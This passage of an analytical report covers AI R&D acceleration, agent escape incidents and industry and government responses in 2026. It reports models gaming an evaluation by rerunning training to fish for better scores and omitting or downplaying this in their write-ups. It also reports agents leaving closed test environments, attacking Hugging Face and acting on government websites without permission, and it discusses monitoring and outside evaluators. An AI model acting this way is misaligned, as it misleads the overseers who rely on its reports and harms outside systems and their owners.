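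Epoch's tests produced less dramatic results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one in which models had to invent a new training method without internet access. The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Humans had invented this method recently, and the models had not seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 did not improve performance.

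Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Two newer models, whose training data probably included a description of the human method, still didn't match it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models completed about 65 per cent of what Epoch expects from its staff in ordinary research work. Hong repeated the test in November with six models, and none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

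These results are more compatible with METR's than they seem. Epoch tested whether AI could do a whole project alone, while Anthropic's researchers can choose the ideas, catch the mistakes and leave the coding and experiments to AI. A model that does poorly alone can still save researchers a great deal of time. Epoch's main test also involved only one invention. Together, the results suggest that AI already speeds up research considerably but still needs people, which leaves rivals with good researchers some chance to keep up.

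Faster progress would widen a lead in capability even if the time gap stayed the same. If two developers follow the same path three months apart and each gains 14 points a year on the index, the leader is 3.5 points ahead. If both move ten times as fast, the lead grows to 35 points. The leader might then be able to do things that its rival could neither match nor defend against. It would also need to keep its methods secret, which companies have found difficult so far.

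A decisive win of this sort would come too late, because it depends on the ability that safety researchers want to see under control first. Its effect on safety budgets would depend on how far behind the leader believed its rivals were. A company sure of its lead could spend several months on testing and lose nothing. But if each month were worth more than the last, a company that thought a rival was three months behind would have a stronger reason to hurry than any company has today.

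## Incidents, pledges and government action in the AI industry

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but by mid-September the heads of three rival developers were publicly calling for a slowdown. The months since July are an early test of whether an external shock or an agreed limit could end the AI race.

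### Models that entered real systems

OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents being tested had acted on the internet without permission, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Some of these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. It had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. The July escape at OpenAI was more worrying in one respect because, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the developer in the other cases known by August had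 given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

OpenAI strengthened its test environments and its monitoring in August. On 20 September, another agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI said it would not restart the training run involved.

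The same article reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. It then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

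The number of known incidents depends partly on how hard developers look for them. Most reports came from the companies themselves, and an outside evaluator, Transluce, found signs of other incidents that OpenAI has not confirmed. A rise in reports could therefore mean models are behaving worse, companies are searching more carefully, or both.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, behaving as badly as those in the Hugging Face attack, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to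 it.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access as its employees. The outsiders check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
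3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. In September, Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone, and he said that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Gan's model depends on a similar assumption.

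Sam Altman of OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said development needed to slow down. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman supports shared standards and independent auditors but, like Amodei, says pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Companies can endorse pacing in general more easily than they can agree on a particular speed.

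### "Then slow down"

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies are free to slow down without new rules. The law does allow this, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some training. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to competitors that don't. In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduced the danger, but most of it remained.

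Other critics suspect commercial motives. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit itself. The critics have reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, a slowdown tends to preserve the leaders' positions, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one.

Some of Amodei's other positions fit this theory badly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does in most areas, and that he opposes letting companies escape liability by showing that they complied with AI regulations. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. His motives also matter less if an outside body enforces the rules on Anthropic as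 strictly as on its rivals.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz's more fundamental objection is that Anthropic stays near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to develop stronger models faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind.

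The disagreement is therefore about how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling a few months behind. If it would lose only a little, it could do more good by slowing down, but if its influence depends strongly on being first, staying ahead might be worth the extra pressure on rivals. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruitment, which can't settle the question.

### The White House Accord

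On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection for the most advanced models:

- safety controls on the models
- monitoring inside the company
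- audits by independent outsiders
- oversight by the company's board

The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It creates no legally binding rules and contains no penalties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It leaves room for Congress to legislate later.

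The Accord does not limit how fast a company may develop stronger models, and Gan found that more safety work without such a limit does little to slow a race. The lack of a limit may also make the Accord last longer than the carmakers' 1957 promise, because a company gives up little by complying. Auditors might still find problems that persuade a board to delay a model. Audits could also give the industry practice in letting outsiders check its work, and any later limit on development speed would require such checks.

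### Who has actually slowed down?

The clearest evidence of restraint comes from the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, by 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until it had stronger safeguards |
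| OpenAI, 25 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it had fixed the weakness and tested the system further |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the summer slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was paused.

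OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so its rivals could not have joined it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on each firm seeing fairly quickly what the other is doing. An unannounced pause may make one company's models safer, but it can't reassure anyone else.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced its pause in September, within hours of disclosing several incidents. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. ChatGPT and the public service for software developers kept running. By late October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was among the top models on Epoch's index. OpenAI evidently kept its place at the frontier despite pausing for this long. That makes such pauses practical for a developer, but it also suggests that they did little to slow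 the race.

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed because it wanted better protection against theft of the model and more time to improve the model's behaviour. Anthropic says the delay was not a response to any incident. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capability work to safety, which could slow it further.

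Amodei thinks a delay of as little as one year could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is about a ninth of that, and the whole industry would gain that time only if other companies also waited.

### Twice as fast after calling for a slowdown

On 5 November, METR published its finding, described in the previous section, that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees. Amodei published his September essay during the assessment, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

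The result does not show that Anthropic broke a promise. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress in the previous year and a half, so most of the faster period came before the essay. Anthropic had also not yet promised to delay any training. METR would have to repeat the assessment in 2027 to learn whether the essay or the later delay affected the pace of progress.

The delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and then worked at twice its old speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. The delay's actual effect is probably smaller, because only the pretraining of one model stopped.

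Anthropic's releases did not obviously slow either. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch's index, came out less than two months after the essay. Anthropic had presumably started work on it much earlier, so the models of 2027 will be better evidence of whether the company has slowed down.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposed five principles for a federal law. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models, allow testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier in general. The first three principles would help outsiders see the danger, and the last two would directly restrain the race.

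Amodei's proposed speed limit would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

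A fixed wait slows a fast developer more than a slow one. Suppose a company now needs 120 days to produce each new generation of models, and automation later cuts this to 20 days (both numbers are invented). If no research happened during the wait, the company could produce this many generations a year:

| Time needed per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
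| 20 days | 18.3 | 10.7 | 3.3 |

A 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by only a tenth at the slower pace, but by about two-fifths at the faster pace. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the research became. The rule would therefore have its main effect when AI does most of the research, which is the situation safety researchers fear most.

The table exaggerates the slowdown, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A law would also have to define when training ends. Otherwise a company could use a nearly finished model and claim the wait had not begun.

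A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds this hard to accept from the head of one of the largest AI companies.

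Anthropic's waiting period would limit how fast models improve, while OpenAI's plan would cap how far their intelligence could exceed a person's. An evaluator could count the days of a wait, but that gap in intelligence is much harder to measure, especially when models are better at some tasks than others. If somebody worked out how to measure it, a cap could give more lasting protection, because models limited only in their rate of improvement would eventually reach any level of capability.

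### Could a slowdown be illegal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree not to compete. Under this law, an agreement among AI developers to delay better models could look much like the alleged agreement among carmakers to delay pollution controls. The law provides no simple test for whether a delay protects the public or profits.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may discourage even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. He considers joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources. These carry less legal risk than a shared limit on the speed of development, because companies could still compete to build the best model.

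On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American courts generally require evidence that rivals actually agreed, and executives can share an opinion without making a deal. But even a weak case could make company lawyers more cautious.

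Hassabis and Amodei have said they would favour a pause if their rivals paused too, but the legal problem makes this hard to act on. Each company needs to know what the others will do, and the conversation in which they tell each other could be used as evidence against them.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because a company can pause alone or let in evaluators without an exemption, but it might need one to negotiate a common speed with competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

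Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The law could restrain all of them at once, as it did with cigarette advertising, without requiring any of them to trust the rest.

### What METR could and could not see

METR's November assessment is an early trial of the close outside scrutiny that Amodei proposes. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access to their models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence for them.

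Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, since the best evidence of how quickly a company is improving includes its methods. A rival that used this evidence to check Anthropic's speed would also learn how to match it. An evaluator can partly solve this by seeing all the evidence and telling outsiders only whether the company has kept to a limit, though the outsiders then have to trust the evaluator.

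Even with complete access, the acceleration would be hard to measure. METR estimated it at between 1.3 and 3 times, and said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a law had limited companies to 1.5 times their previous speed, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying.

Evaluators could more easily check a rule about a particular action, such as starting a large training run or using a new model for research within 90 days. But such rules are also easier for companies to work around, for example by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Lawmakers may have to choose between a rule that inspectors can enforce and one that covers everything they care about.

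### Washington and Beijing

In September, Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Yet Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

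A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, a quick call might persuade the second country's government that the attack was an accident. But a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The American nuclear stockpile kept growing for another four years, and the Soviet one for more than twenty.

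Trump and Amodei both think that the United States leads, but Trump wants to protect the lead by going at full speed, while Amodei thinks it leaves room for precautions. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a six-week delay set American companies back by that much, it would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead. It would use up nearly half if the lead were about three months, which is how far behind Raschka estimated the best open-weight model to be. American companies could therefore stay ahead after a few delays of this size, but not after the year or two that Amodei would like, unless China slowed down too.

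Amodei describes several levels of international agreement, which get harder to reach as they become more useful:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that can improve itself

He compares the last of these to Cold War treaties that limited missiles but left each side able to deter an attack. The comparison is only partly convincing. A country with a few hundred well-protected missiles can deter one with many more, but nobody knows whether a country with slightly weaker AI would be safe in the same way, or whether a small lead could grow into a decisive one. If it could, each government would have a strong reason to cheat.

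Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. This would preserve the American lead during the talks and might give China a reason to negotiate. But it would also mean asking China to slow down while accepting a permanent disadvantage. Germany rejected British offers of this kind before 1914.

### What is missing compared with limits that held

Earlier limits worked best when rivals could see violations and somebody could punish them, or when each side had good reason to keep to the limit anyway. The Washington Treaty needed no inspectors because battleships are hard to hide, while the American carmakers could break their promise in secret. The measures now in place or under discussion for AI compare with these conditions as follows:

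| Measure | Limits speed? | Who could notice a violation? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Auditors | None |
| A company's own pause | Yes, for that company | Staff, and any evaluators inside | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | Embedded evaluators | Congress would have to set one |
| Hotline between the United States and China | No | The government that receives no call | None |

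Only the proposed law could combine a speed limit, inspection and a penalty, and Congress has not passed it. Its prospects may improve. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and notes that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. After a worse AI accident, Amodei's outline could become the basis for a law, as Kefauver's drug bill did after thalidomide, but someone would first have to turn the outline into a bill.

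The incidents of 2026 were too mild to show what such an accident would do. They led OpenAI to pause some of its most advanced training and helped persuade several executives to support a slowdown. But Anthropic, whose models had been involved in less serious incidents, paused only non-essential training in response, and it gives other reasons for its delay in November. An accident at one company might therefore give its rivals an advantage unless a government stopped all of them together.

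Motives can also change after an agreement begins. OpenAI said in September that it would put off going public this year while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its own plans to sell shares. Once outside investors own part of a company, a six-week delay costs them money too. Anthropic has not yet had to choose between another delay and a falling share price.
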